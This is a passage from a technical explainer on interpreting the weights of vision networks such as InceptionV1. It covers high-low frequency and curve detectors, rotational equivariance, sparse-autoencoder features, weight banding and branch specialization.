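*Visualizing Weights* shows the same thing in the real network. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector mixed3b 345, but this influence cancels out in the expanded weights between neuron 89 and mixed3b 345. A reader of a diagram of these expanded weights would conclude that fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector, when texture can both excite and inhibit it. The diagram might not look incomplete, because mixed3b 345 also receives input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends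 of lines.

The problem can also affect any other neuron that responds to either of two opposites. In conv2d1, for example, some edge detectors respond regardless of which side of the edge is dark, because they combine first-layer filters that are negatives of each other. Expanding their weights back to the pixels would largely cancel these filters, even though we can read each one on its own. So we can't avoid interpreting the layers in between by expanding everything back to the image, where the units have known meanings.

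A small expanded weight is weak evidence that two neurons are unconnected, because strong positive and negative paths between them can cancel. We can check for this from the weights alone by adding up the positive and negative paths separately. In the miniature network, L has a positive total of 1 and a negative total of −1, which shows the connection but not when each path is open.

### Gradients that keep the ReLU

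Finding out when the paths are open requires putting the ReLUs back. Voss and colleagues name three ways to do this but leave all three for a future article.

One approach is to look for the largest possible gradient between two neurons, which gives the "best case" for excitation. For L in the miniature network this is 1, and a search for the most negative gradient would find −1. The search can cover all possible inputs, so it doesn't strictly need a dataset. But the maximum may occur only on an input that no photograph resembles, and ruling this out requires data to restrict the search to realistic images. Adding up the positive paths gives an upper limit without any search, but that limit can be too high, because some hidden neurons, such as A and B, can never be active together.

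Another option is to take the gradient on a particular example, though this requires data as well as weights. When L = 1 and R = 0, A is on and B is off, so the gradients for L and R are 1 and −1. When L = 0 and R = 1, they are −1 and 1. Each pair of gradients is correct for small changes to its input, but neither describes the neuron's behaviour in general.

The most ambitious option is to compute gradients on many examples and factorise them. This relies on data even more heavily, since the cases it finds depend on the images chosen. Factorisation can keep the two directions of texture change apart, whereas averaging the gradients would give zero again if the directions were equally common. One stacks the gradients into a matrix with a row for each image and looks for a few patterns that combine to reproduce all the rows. If each image may contain only a non-negative amount of each pattern,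 the miniature network gives two patterns, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), meaning "more texture on the left" and "more texture on the right".

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) trains a substitute for parts of a vision transformer and reads a graph of concepts from the substitute's weights. These weights don't depend on the input, so the graph gives a general description, but the same method can also extract the circuit for a single image. In transformers more generally, researchers can multiply weights along linear routes between components to obtain "virtual weights". These routes contain no ReLU, so the multiplication doesn't leave one out.

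### Expanding over many layers

The method can also be used across more than two layers. Hough, Liu and Ryan's *clip enrichment circuits*, a project Voss mentored, applied it to the image side of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text. They ranked units by the size of their expanded weights onto a chosen unit. For a unit that seemed to detect woolly hats, the strongest positive connections came from units for domes and for clothes racks or aisles, and the strongest negative ones came from units for sombreros and boots. They suggest that the hat unit may detect roundness partly through the dome unit.

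That is a plausible guess, but even a correct ranking of connections can explain very little when the units are hard to label. For another unit they examined, the strongest negative connections included one with a unit that had no single clear meaning and one with a unit they called "computer chip", which also responded to wind turbines, oil and shipping containers.

A large expanded weight may also follow a path that contributes little. CLIP's image network has shortcuts that carry activations past a block of convolutions and add them to the block's output. Hough and colleagues estimated that for around 86% of channels in the final layer, over 90% of the input came through the shortcut. Expanded weights through the convolutions would describe only a small part of those channels' input. The researchers are cautious about the estimate because they measured it on feature visualizations rather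 than photographs.

They also found that the earlier the starting layer, the fewer of its units had near-zero connections to the last convolutional layer. They interpret this as a sign that early features contribute to many later ones. A diagram of only the few strongest connections is therefore likely to leave out more of the total when it spans more layers.

The spatial grids often become smooth over several layers. *Visualizing Weights* shows expanded weights from conv2d1 to mixed3b 268 that form rounded positive and negative regions, like drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues say this example is typical. They think it suggests rich spatial structure on the scale of several layers, but they don't know how to interpret it.

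Some of the smoothness could come from the multiplication itself. Averaging over three neighbouring positions, three times in a row, gives weights in the proportions 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, which form a smooth hump even though each step weights its three positions equally. Replacing max pooling with averaging would also add smoothness. Expanding the weights of an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the pattern is learned and how much comes from the architecture and the method.

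## Visual features traced through the weights of InceptionV1

A diagram of weights can suggest how a neuron works, but researchers still have to test that explanation. The Circuits researchers inferred algorithms from weight diagrams and tested them for two families of neurons in InceptionV1. For the high-low frequency detectors, the weights helped them choose between two explanations of how the neurons get their orientation. For the curve detectors, they learned enough from the weights to build a working copy by hand.

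### What high-low frequency detectors respond to

Fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes them as a surprise. Researchers might expect an image classifier to learn curve detectors because animals have them, but they had no such reason to expect these neurons. The neurons are therefore a useful test of whether people who read weights find only the features they already had in mind.

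The photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, mixed3a 136, show subjects such as a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers. Often the detailed object is in focus against a blurred background. But the neuron also responds to the text of a watermark, and to an MP3 player's brushed metal casing next to its shiny screen. It therefore detects a change in texture, whether or not the change marks the edge of an object.

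To measure the responses more precisely, the researchers generated artificial images whose two halves had patterns of different frequencies, then rotated the images and varied the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family as a whole covered all 360 degrees. The full circle is needed because a pattern that is fine on the left is different from one that is fine on the right, and different neurons detect them.

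### Where the orientation comes from

The researchers thought of at least two ways such a detector could acquire its orientation. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, and each detector might combine the ones that share its direction. Or conv2d2 might supply only textures without any direction, and the detector might create the direction by weighting them differently on each side.

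The terms for this come from *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A feature is invariant to rotation if rotating the image leaves its activation unchanged. A family of features is equivariant if rotating the image shifts the activation from one member to another. The detectors would form an "equivariant→equivariant" circuit if they inherited their direction from earlier features, and an "invariant→equivariant" circuit if they created it from textures.

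These explanations predict different weights. An input that already detects the right change of texture is useful anywhere along the boundary, so its grid of weights should be a positive stripe down the middle. Detectors with different orientations should rely on different inputs. An input that detects only fine texture is evidence for the boundary on one side and against it on the other, so its grid should be half positive and half negative. All the detectors could share that input.

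The weights mostly fit the second prediction. The strongest inputs to mixed3a 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors have similar grids in different orientations. The inputs to all of them fall into the same two groups, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones.

The high-frequency and low-frequency factors from one-sided NMF match these two groups, which is evidence that the groups aren't just an artefact of sorting the grids by eye. The researchers found similar factors one layer further back, in conv2d1. Each factor combines several neurons. In the high-frequency factor from conv2d2, for example, the five largest contributions range from 0.93 down to 0.55.

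The researchers' tests on artificial textures confirmed that the factors respond to high and low frequency. Rotating the textures barely changed the responses. The factors therefore carry almost no information about direction, so the direction must come mainly from the arrangement of the weights.

### How the arrangement produces a direction

The spatial factors are close to being negatives of each other. Wherever fine texture excites a detector, smooth texture inhibits it, and vice versa. The researchers also noticed a 1-2-1 pattern in the columns of the grids, which reminded them of the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in brightness. A simplified detector can therefore use the Sobel filter's weights for fine texture,

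(1, 0, −1)
(2, 0, −2)
(1, 0, −1)

and the same numbers with opposite signs for smooth texture. Suppose each texture has an activation of 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere, and the cells on the boundary itself contain neither. Without a bias, the detector gives:

| Texture in the window | Weighted sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 8 | 8 |
| The same boundary turned by 45 degrees | 6 | 6 |
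| Fine above, smooth below | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −8 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The response weakens gradually as the boundary turns, as do the measured responses of the real neurons. Uniform texture has no effect because the two sides cancel. Rotating the grid 90 degrees gives a detector for fine texture above and smooth texture below, using the same inputs.

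The real neurons don't follow this scheme perfectly. One conv2d2 neuron, number 181, seems to detect a contrast between two textures, so it already has a direction. If mixed3a 70 inherited that direction, its weights from neuron 181 should form a positive stripe. Instead, they look like the weights from an ordinary fine-texture detector, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to fine texture than its label implies. This is a reasonable guess, but it also shows how people can respond to unexpected weights by revising a neuron's label rather than the theory.

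The factors may also explain why the detailed side of the feature visualizations contains only greens and magentas. Those colours slightly activate the high-frequency factor in InceptionV1, so an optimiser that increases the activation would add them even if the detector's main function is unrelated to colour.

### What the next layer does with them

A neuron's outgoing weights provide a separate check on its label. If these neurons detect a change of texture, later neurons should use them where that change is informative.

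The researchers ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries between objects. The researchers call this by far the detectors' main use, though the other twelve neurons do something else. The detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, hourglass shapes and textures that differ between centre and surround.

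The boundary detectors have similar weights from high-low frequency detectors of opposite polarity, so the expanded weights to mixed3b 345 cancel. Neuron 314 in mixed3b detects a double boundary, and high-low frequency detectors inhibit it through negative weights where the object should continue without a break.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes boundary detectors as the apparent "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. This is plausible because training keeps a feature only if later layers benefit from it. The weights of a finished network can show that boundary detectors use the feature, but not that this is why training produced it.

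### The same circuit in other networks

The researchers found individual neurons of the same kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these three networks and InceptionV1, the detectors appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through, measured as the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The researchers also factorised the detectors' weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and each time got one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns.

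This result is the researchers' main answer to their own caveat about InceptionV1's bottleneck. It is also better evidence for a shared circuit than similar-looking neurons would be. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues noted that two neurons can have highly correlated activations and still represent different things, such as a fur texture and a dog's body. They wanted to see the same weights between the same features in several models, but said they had only anecdotal evidence at the time. The article on high-low frequency detectors makes this comparison for one step of one circuit.

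However, the networks are all convolutional image classifiers, and most of the examples come from networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers also found candidate detectors for three orientations in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, so the feature doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet's many dogs. It could still depend on blurred backgrounds, which photographs of places also have. The researchers accept that one could construct a dataset where the detectors wouldn't form.

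*Zoom In* reports that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might also exist in animal brains, and argues that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence that different systems learn the same features. In 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues published *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, which combined recordings of mouse neurons with models that predict how those neurons respond. They used the models to generate very different images that should all excite the same neuron, and tested predictions in living mice. Some neurons' receptive fields had two parts, one that responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts and another that responds to a fixed low-frequency pattern.

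The mouse neurons respond very similarly to the neurons in mixed3a, but not in quite the same way. InceptionV1's low-frequency factor responds to smooth textures in general, not to one fixed pattern. The factors in InceptionV1 also came from its weights, and a similar response doesn't show that the mouse neurons have similar connections.

### How the weights build a curve detector

Layer mixed3b has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Before they looked at any weights, the researchers had several reasons to think these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate them contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Drawings of curves activate each detector only near its expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect. Gradually rotating a photograph that activates one detector weakens that detector's response and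 strengthens the response of the detector for the next orientation.

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Many neurons in its first layer are Gabor filters, which detect a short edge at a particular angle with a particular side dark. The second layer combines filters at the same angle to detect an edge whichever side is dark. Its convolution is only 1 × 1, so it can't combine neighbouring positions into a longer shape. The third layer, conv2d2, can because its convolution is 3 × 3. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves. Early curve detectors appear in mixed3a, and the curve detectors in mixed3b combine them with lines.

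The rule at each of these stages is similar. In his summary of the work, Rohin Shah describes each family of shapes as having positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps to build. The tangent is a curve's direction at a given point. Along an arc with a radius of 60 pixels, it turns by about 29 degrees every 30 pixels. A horizontal line detector therefore fits the middle of an arch, while one tilted by 29 degrees fits a point 30 pixels further along. A neuron excited by each line detector only where that detector's angle fits the curve would respond strongly when all the pieces are in place.

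Line detectors alone can't distinguish the middle of an arch from the middle of a bowl, because both are horizontal there. Early curve detectors can, because they respond to the direction of the bend. Each one excites the later detector with the same orientation all along the curve, and inhibits the later detector with the opposite orientation along that detector's curve. A bowl therefore reduces the arch detector's activation, even where the two shapes have the same tangent.

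The curve detectors also respond slightly more to curves with short perpendicular lines along them and to curves with different colours on either side. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* traces a possible source of the colour effect to the line detectors. Neurons that detect a contrast between two colours excite a line detector if the colours change across the line, and inhibit it if they change along the line.

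In the next layer, mixed4a, one circle detector has weights that place each curve detector where its curve would form part of the circle. A detector for "evolutes", the researchers' term for curves that face away from the centre, combines the curve detectors in the opposite orientation. The same article describes related patterns two layers earlier, where small curves feed a small circle detector, and one layer earlier, where medium curves feed a medium evolute detector.

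### Rotation in the weights

The grids of the ten curve detectors rotate to match their labelled orientations. A match at every orientation would be unlikely if the labels were wrong or the pattern were due to chance.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* relates this to the usual mathematical definition. Let x be an image and let f(x) be a list of ten numbers, the activations of the curve detectors at one position. Let g be a rotation by a tenth of a turn about that position. The family is equivariant if

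f(g · x) = g · f(x)

The article claims that, for the curve detectors, rotating the image and then measuring the activations gives approximately the same result as measuring the activations of the original image and moving each one along to the next detector.

The weights have a matching symmetry. For a neuron a that feeds a neuron b, each at a particular position,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T rotates the positions and orientations of both neurons together. The weight depends only on how b is placed and turned relative to a. An ordinary convolution enforces the same rule for shifts across the image. Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture enforces it for rotations, so training must have produced the symmetry.

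This leaves much less to explain. If ten early curve detectors fed ten later ones, there would be 100 grids to understand. If the rule held exactly, ten of them would determine the other 90. Shah estimates that this kind of symmetry makes the curve circuit about 50 times simpler to understand, because many of the earlier families also have it.

High-low frequency detectors show the rotational symmetry most simply, because their inputs have no orientation and only the output neuron rotates. In the curve circuit, the inputs and outputs both rotate, so one has to look at their relative orientation. Line detectors repeat after half a turn, because a line then looks the same, and some neurons that detect hatched textures repeat after a quarter turn. In the middle layers, rotated families become less common than mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that face left and right.

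The symmetry is less perfect than the diagrams suggest. The article illustrates the curve circuit with four detectors at right angles to one another. Its researchers state that they chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing. Readers can check for cherry-picking in *An Overview of Early Vision*, where clicking on a neuron displays its weights to the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the layer before and the layer after.

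The researchers also trained a new network to see whether enforced symmetry would lead to the same features. Half of its neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies, and the other half had to ignore rotation. They didn't try to tune it and its accuracy was "abysmal", but its mixed3b layer contained counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur. This match is interesting because the architecture guaranteed the rotated copies but didn't determine which features they would detect.

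Curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, according to *Zoom In*. That comparison covers only the features, but the factorised weights of the high-low frequency detectors show that part of a circuit also recurs across models.

### A curve detector built by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests the account of the curve circuit by following it to build an artificial network, which should detect curves if the account is correct. Olah made the first version of the network, and Cammarata developed it further for the article.

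Olah's slides call the copy a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program without consulting its code. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Shah reports that the circuit has around 50,000 parameters and that the author who chose their values did so without looking at the original network. A short program can produce that many numbers because the weights follow rules. For example, a rule could give a line detector a positive weight where its angle is close to the curve's tangent and a negative weight where it is far from it, and the program could apply that rule to every position and orientation.

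The researchers then showed both networks artificial curves of various radii and orientations and compared the activations. They report that the hand-built neurons "approximate the natural ones".

This is strong evidence that the mechanism described is sufficient to detect curves. A verbal account of a circuit, such as "lines and early curves combine into curves", could sound complete but leave out a connection that the circuit needs. A hand-built network has no unnoticed connections, because someone had to choose every weight.

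The copy can't show that the original neuron uses only the lines. Suppose the original computes max(0, 2a + c), where a measures how well the lines fit and c measures some property of texture. A copy that computes max(0, 2a) will match it perfectly on any set of drawings where c is zero. The two will differ only on images that contain the texture.

According to Shah, the copy was not robust to colours and textures, while the original neurons were. The original must therefore contain some machinery that the copy lacks, perhaps including the connections from colour contrast to lines. So the account of how the network detects the shape covers only part of what the neurons do, though this doesn't refute it.

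The people who designed the copy had studied InceptionV1 for years and knew which families of neurons to include, so they did not discover the algorithm independently. The copy tests whether they had understood those families well enough to reproduce their behaviour. Evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way has to come from its own weights, where the same excitation and inhibition appear.

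Editing InceptionV1 itself could show how much the remaining weights matter. Setting every weight outside the described circuit to zero and repeating the tests would show whether the known connections are sufficient, and removing only those connections would show whether they are necessary. Olah's slides describe an edit to a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This shows that the network relies on that neuron, which a copy could not have shown.

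### The curve detectors that neurons didn't reveal

All of this work treated single neurons as the features. At some orientations, none of the ten curve detectors responds strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that combinations of neurons represent these missing orientations, so the gaps need not mean that InceptionV1 detects those curves less well.

She used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of directions:

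x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction across the neurons and is a candidate feature. Each f is the amount of that feature in x. Training penalises large values of f, so most are zero for any given input. There can be far more directions than neurons. Gorton used eight times as many for the branch of mixed3b that contains most of the curve detectors, and trained on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph.

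She then repeated the earlier tests with artificial curves of different radii and orientations. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations between those of the known detectors, where no single neuron responded.

Neuron 359 in mixed3b shows how researchers could miss curve features by studying individual neurons. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, and researchers already suspected it was polysemantic. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected this last feature was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The combined feature weakened and the single-orientation features strengthened, which supports her suspicion.

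The weights into and out of neuron 359 are therefore ambiguous, as with any polysemantic neuron. The hand-built network doesn't test any of this, because its designers gave each feature its own neurons.

The results also affect the labels for neurons that use high-low frequency detectors. The earlier work lists one of these, neuron 376 in mixed3b, as an object boundary detector. Gorton describes it as a boundary detector with a preference for fur on one side, and her autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. The label "boundary detector" was fair, but it didn't distinguish these two features, which may need different weights.

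Gorton calls the study a very early report. She believes its examples are typical but did not test this systematically. It is also unclear what finding a missing detector means, because curves can have any orientation, and a method with more directions available may simply divide a continuous range into smaller pieces. In a later paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous surface in the space of activations. If so, the number of curve detectors would depend partly on the method, and neither ten nor any larger number would be the true count.

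The later paper supports the idea that the rotated families are real. *An Overview of Early Vision* had warned that its families were ad hoc human groupings, and that some were only categories of convenience. Gorton trained a network to find features that predict how mixed3b would respond to 32 versions of the same image (sixteen rotations and their mirror images). She counted two features as similar if some rotation or reflection turned one into the other. The features fell into clusters that largely matched the families people had identified by hand. Comparing a feature with rotated versions of itself also showed that curve detectors repeat only after a full turn, while a line detector repeats after half a turn.

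Neither result replicates the gap-filling test. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a related method to the same network and builds on Gorton's work, but its conclusions are about how features are distributed across branches and layers. The claim that combinations of neurons fill the gaps still needs a systematic test, and the weights could provide part of it. If mixed4a uses the extra curves, its circle detectors should have positive weights along each curve's direction, at the positions where a curve of that orientation would complete the circle.

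## Weight patterns that span whole layers

Some patterns in the weights are visible only when researchers display a whole layer at once, unlike a curve detector and its inputs, which they can study without looking at the rest of the layer. Researchers have learned a good deal from experiments about what produces these layer-wide patterns, but much less about what they do in the network.

### Stripes in the last layer

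Ludwig Schubert, one of the Circuits researchers, accidentally found weight banding and thought it was a bug. When the researchers used one-sided NMF to turn each neuron's weights into three colours, the neurons in InceptionV1's mixed5b layer looked strikingly alike, with horizontal stripes across the window. *Weight Banding* reports similar stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

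The stripes mean that a neuron's weights depend on how far above or below it an input lies, but hardly on how far to the left or right. A network could plausibly learn this from photographs, where the sky is nearly always above the ground but most objects can face either way.

The researchers suspect that the stripes compensate for global average pooling. After the last convolution, many networks average each channel's grid of activations into a single number. A fully connected layer then computes each class's score as a separate weighted sum of these averages. The averages show how much of a feature the image contains but not where it is. A neuron can preserve some information about position by responding to a vertical arrangement of features before the averaging.

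Suppose a column has four cells, and the middle two contain sky above grass. The sky and grass channels each have an activation of 1 in one cell and 0 in the others, so both averages are 1/4. They would be the same if the grass were above the sky. Now add a neuron that computes

max(0, s + g − 1)

where s is the sky activation in one cell and g is the grass activation in the cell below. If the sky is above the grass, the neuron outputs 1 at one of its three positions, and its average is 1/3. If the order is reversed, it outputs 0 everywhere. The vertical order therefore survives the averaging. The ReLU is essential, because without it the three outputs add up to −1 in both cases.

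AlexNet fits this explanation. It has no global average pooling, so its fully connected layer can treat each position differently, and that layer's weights vary strongly with vertical position in the image.

### Turning and removing the stripes

Michael Petrov trained variants of a simplified network on ImageNet to find the cause of the stripes. The basic version has six groups of convolutions and ends with global average pooling. Stripes reliably appear in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

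| Change to the simplified network | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes in 5b |
| All images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes in 5b |
| No pooling before the fully connected layer | No stripes in 5b |
| Averaging along each row only | No stripes in 5b, clear stripes in 5a |

A fault in how the software handles rows and columns would have left the stripes horizontal. Because they rotated, their direction must come from the photographs.

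The result of removing the pooling is harder to interpret. The last grid has 7 × 7 positions, so without pooling the fully connected layer needs 49 times as many weights, about 25 million instead of 513,000, and the network overfitted to its training images. Removing the pooling preserved information about position but also made memorisation easier, and either could have affected the last layer's weights. The researchers still consider the result "pretty strong evidence" that pooling causes the stripes.

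Averaging along rows needs only seven times as many weights and keeps vertical position intact. If the stripes exist to preserve vertical position, they should no longer be needed in 5b, and they did disappear there. But the researchers were surprised to find clear stripes one layer earlier, in 5a, and describe them as reappearing. The basic network usually has stripes in the layers before 5b too, so these may have been there all along.

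The researchers then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the same two main changes. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept stripes much like its original ones. Pooling can therefore cause banding, but stripes can also form without it. The researchers don't explain why VGG19 differs.

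None of these experiments measured whether the network uses the stripes to classify images. One could test this by averaging each neuron's last-layer weights down every column, which would remove their vertical variation, and then measuring the loss of accuracy. Averaging along the rows instead should do little harm, so it would be a useful comparison. The researchers don't know whether banding is good or bad for a network. The stripes seem to carry useful information, but channels that encode position may have less room to represent relationships between features.

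### Neurons that gather in one branch

Some networks have branches, sequences of layers that run side by side and exchange no information until they rejoin. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers this way to train it on two graphics processors. They noticed that one branch had learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other detectors for broad areas of colour.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this division recurs when AlexNet is retrained, when the first layers of other architectures are split in two, and when the training images show places instead of ImageNet's objects. AlexNet's two branches have the same design, so the architecture does not favour either one for colour. In AlexNet's later layers, the researchers saw only dozens of small clusters and found it hard to rule out noise.

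The division is clearer in InceptionV1, where most layers have four branches with different window sizes. In mixed3a, the 5 × 5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that compare black and white with colour. In mixed3b, the 5 × 5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that the researchers classify as curve-related, such as detectors for curves, circles and spirals.

The researchers propose a feedback loop during training. Later neurons in a branch receive input only from the branch's earlier neurons, so they learn features that can be built from those inputs. Training then pushes the earlier neurons to supply more inputs of the same kind.

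The researchers suggest that something similar happens in residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, which makes the blocks act partly like parallel branches. They say that blocks typically specialise in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, but give no counts.

### How unlikely is the grouping?

If neurons of each type landed in branches at random, one black-and-white versus colour detector would have a 32/256, or 1/8, chance of being in the 5 × 5 branch. Treating the nine as independent gives

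(1/8)⁹ = 1/134,217,728, or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

For the 30 curve-related neurons, the chance is 96/480, or 1/5, each:

(1/5)³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹

These agree with the researchers' figures of less than 1 in 10⁸ and less than 1 in 10²⁰. The exact probabilities are even smaller, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.7 × 10⁻²³, because each neuron placed in the branch leaves one fewer space for the others.

However, the calculation assumes that the researchers chose the category and branch in advance, but they had already browsed the neurons. If they could have noticed any of 1,000 categories in any of four branches, both probabilities should be multiplied by 4,000. This raises the first to about 0.00003 and leaves the second negligible.

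A more serious problem is that the category boundaries are flexible. The 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b also contains a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curves. Someone has to decide which of these count as curve-related, and may already know which branch each neuron is in. If ten curve-related neurons in other branches had been filed under other headings, the 5 × 5 branch would really hold 30 out of 40. The probability of at least 30 by chance would still be about 1 in 10 trillion. If the researchers had missed three colour detectors, the true count would be 9 out of 12, with a probability of about 1 in 900,000, or 0.005 after multiplying by 4,000. The colour result is therefore less secure than the curve result, which easily survives a generous correction.

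A tiny probability of all 30 curve features landing in one branch by chance rules out only random placement. Window size could also explain the grouping, because if curve features needed the large window to combine lines at different positions, they would all be in that branch without any feedback loop.

The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5 × 5 branch has no curves in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. If window size alone determined what a branch learned, the 5 × 5 branches in both layers should have learned the same features. The argument is reasonable but relies on a single pair of layers. Retraining InceptionV1 with the same window size in every branch would be a better test.

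### Groups in networks without branches

Branches might only expose a grouping that forms anyway. Networks without branches also learn Gabor and colour filters in their first layer. If the two kinds of filter mostly connect to different neurons in the second layer, splitting the network could just put each group in its own branch.

The researchers looked for such groups in the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches. The second layer has a 1 × 1 window, so these weights form a matrix with one number for each pair of neurons. The researchers took the absolute value of every weight and applied SVD to the resulting matrix.

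Taking absolute values keeps the strength of each connection but discards its sign. If one colour filter excites a second-layer neuron and another inhibits it, both are important inputs to that neuron, but SVD on the original weights could place them at opposite ends of a factor. SVD on the absolute weights treats them as similar.

Suppose two colour filters and two Gabor filters feed four second-layer neurons, and the absolute weights are

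(5, 5, 1, 1)
(5, 5, 1, 1)
(1, 1, 5, 5)
(1, 1, 5, 5)

where each row is a first-layer filter. The largest part of the SVD has the factor (1, 1, 1, 1), which only reflects that all four filters have equally strong connections overall. The next has the factor (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates colour from Gabor filters. Subtracting the average weight of 3 from every entry removes the first part, so the separation becomes the largest. The credits in *Branch Specialization* call the method PCA (principal component analysis), which normally subtracts averages before this kind of decomposition.

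In the real network, the largest factor separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to follow frequency. The researchers report the same separation by colour in a copy trained on photographs of places. They therefore predicted that a network with more than two branches would also divide its filters by frequency. A small model with four branches in its first layer roughly matched this prediction. One branch learned high-frequency black-and-white filters, another mid-frequency filters that were mostly black and white, a third mid-frequency colour filters, and the last low-frequency colour filters.

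This is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it comes from one model and the researchers judged the filters by eye. SVD always produces a largest factor, even for neurons whose connections vary gradually, so a separation along that factor doesn't prove that there are two distinct groups. The analysis covers only the first two layers, so we can't tell from it whether curve features would form a group in mixed3b without branches.

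### Branches in small networks

*What Matters in Branch Specialization*, a 2021 workshop submission, tests what each branch of a network does. The researchers trained small two-branch networks to report two properties of an image of a Gabor patch (a blurred patch of stripes), then removed one branch by setting its output to zero and measured the error.

When one branch was convolutional and the other fully connected, the convolutional branch handled the patch's angle and the fully connected branch handled its average colour in all ten training runs. This suggests that a branch's architecture can determine its role, as assumed in the objection about window size. But identical convolutional branches also tended to specialise when the tasks were angle and size. The table shows the average squared error on the angle task.

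| Network and training | Intact | Less important branch removed | More important branch removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, angle and colour together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, angle and size together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Angle and size, alternating every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Angle and size, alternating every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

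With ten epochs (passes through the training data) between switches, both branches contributed to both tasks, so the training schedule also affects specialisation. But that network's error on the angle task was more than ten times as high, so the sharing may partly reflect incomplete learning.

These results support the idea that branches can specialise without differing in architecture. However, the tasks are far simpler than recognising photographs, and the network had separate outputs that it could divide between the branches. InceptionV1 has no separate outputs for curves and colour.

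### Branches and learned features

Counting neurons can also miss features that combine neurons from several branches. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all of mixed3b and found that curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch. But other features drew on several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss them.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extends this to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders have 16 times as many features as the layer has neurons, with exactly 32 active at a time. For each feature, the study measures how much of its direction comes from neurons in a given branch. In mixed4d, animal-part features drew about 0.4 to 0.6 of their direction from the 5 × 5 branch, while colour features drew heavily on the 1 × 1 branch.

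A share of 0.4 to 0.6 for the 5 × 5 branch would be a modest preference if the share is a ratio of L2 norms, but a much stronger one if it is a ratio of squared norms. The branch contains 64 of mixed4d's 528 neurons, so a direction spread equally over all 528 would have a share of √(64/528), or about 0.35, using L2 norms and about 0.12 using squared norms.

The study also finds animal features in the 5 × 5 branches of several successive layers and concludes that specialisation is consistent across layers. We would also expect this consistency if window size influences which features a branch learns. The study bases its conclusion on examples and doesn't classify all the features in each branch.

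### Depthwise filters

Many newer image classifiers use depthwise separable convolutions, which divide the work of an ordinary convolution into two steps. A depthwise convolution applies one grid to each input channel, instead of one for every pair of input and output channels, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position. Leaving out any steps in between, output channel k is

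y[k] = Σ P[k, c] · (D[c] ∗ x[c])

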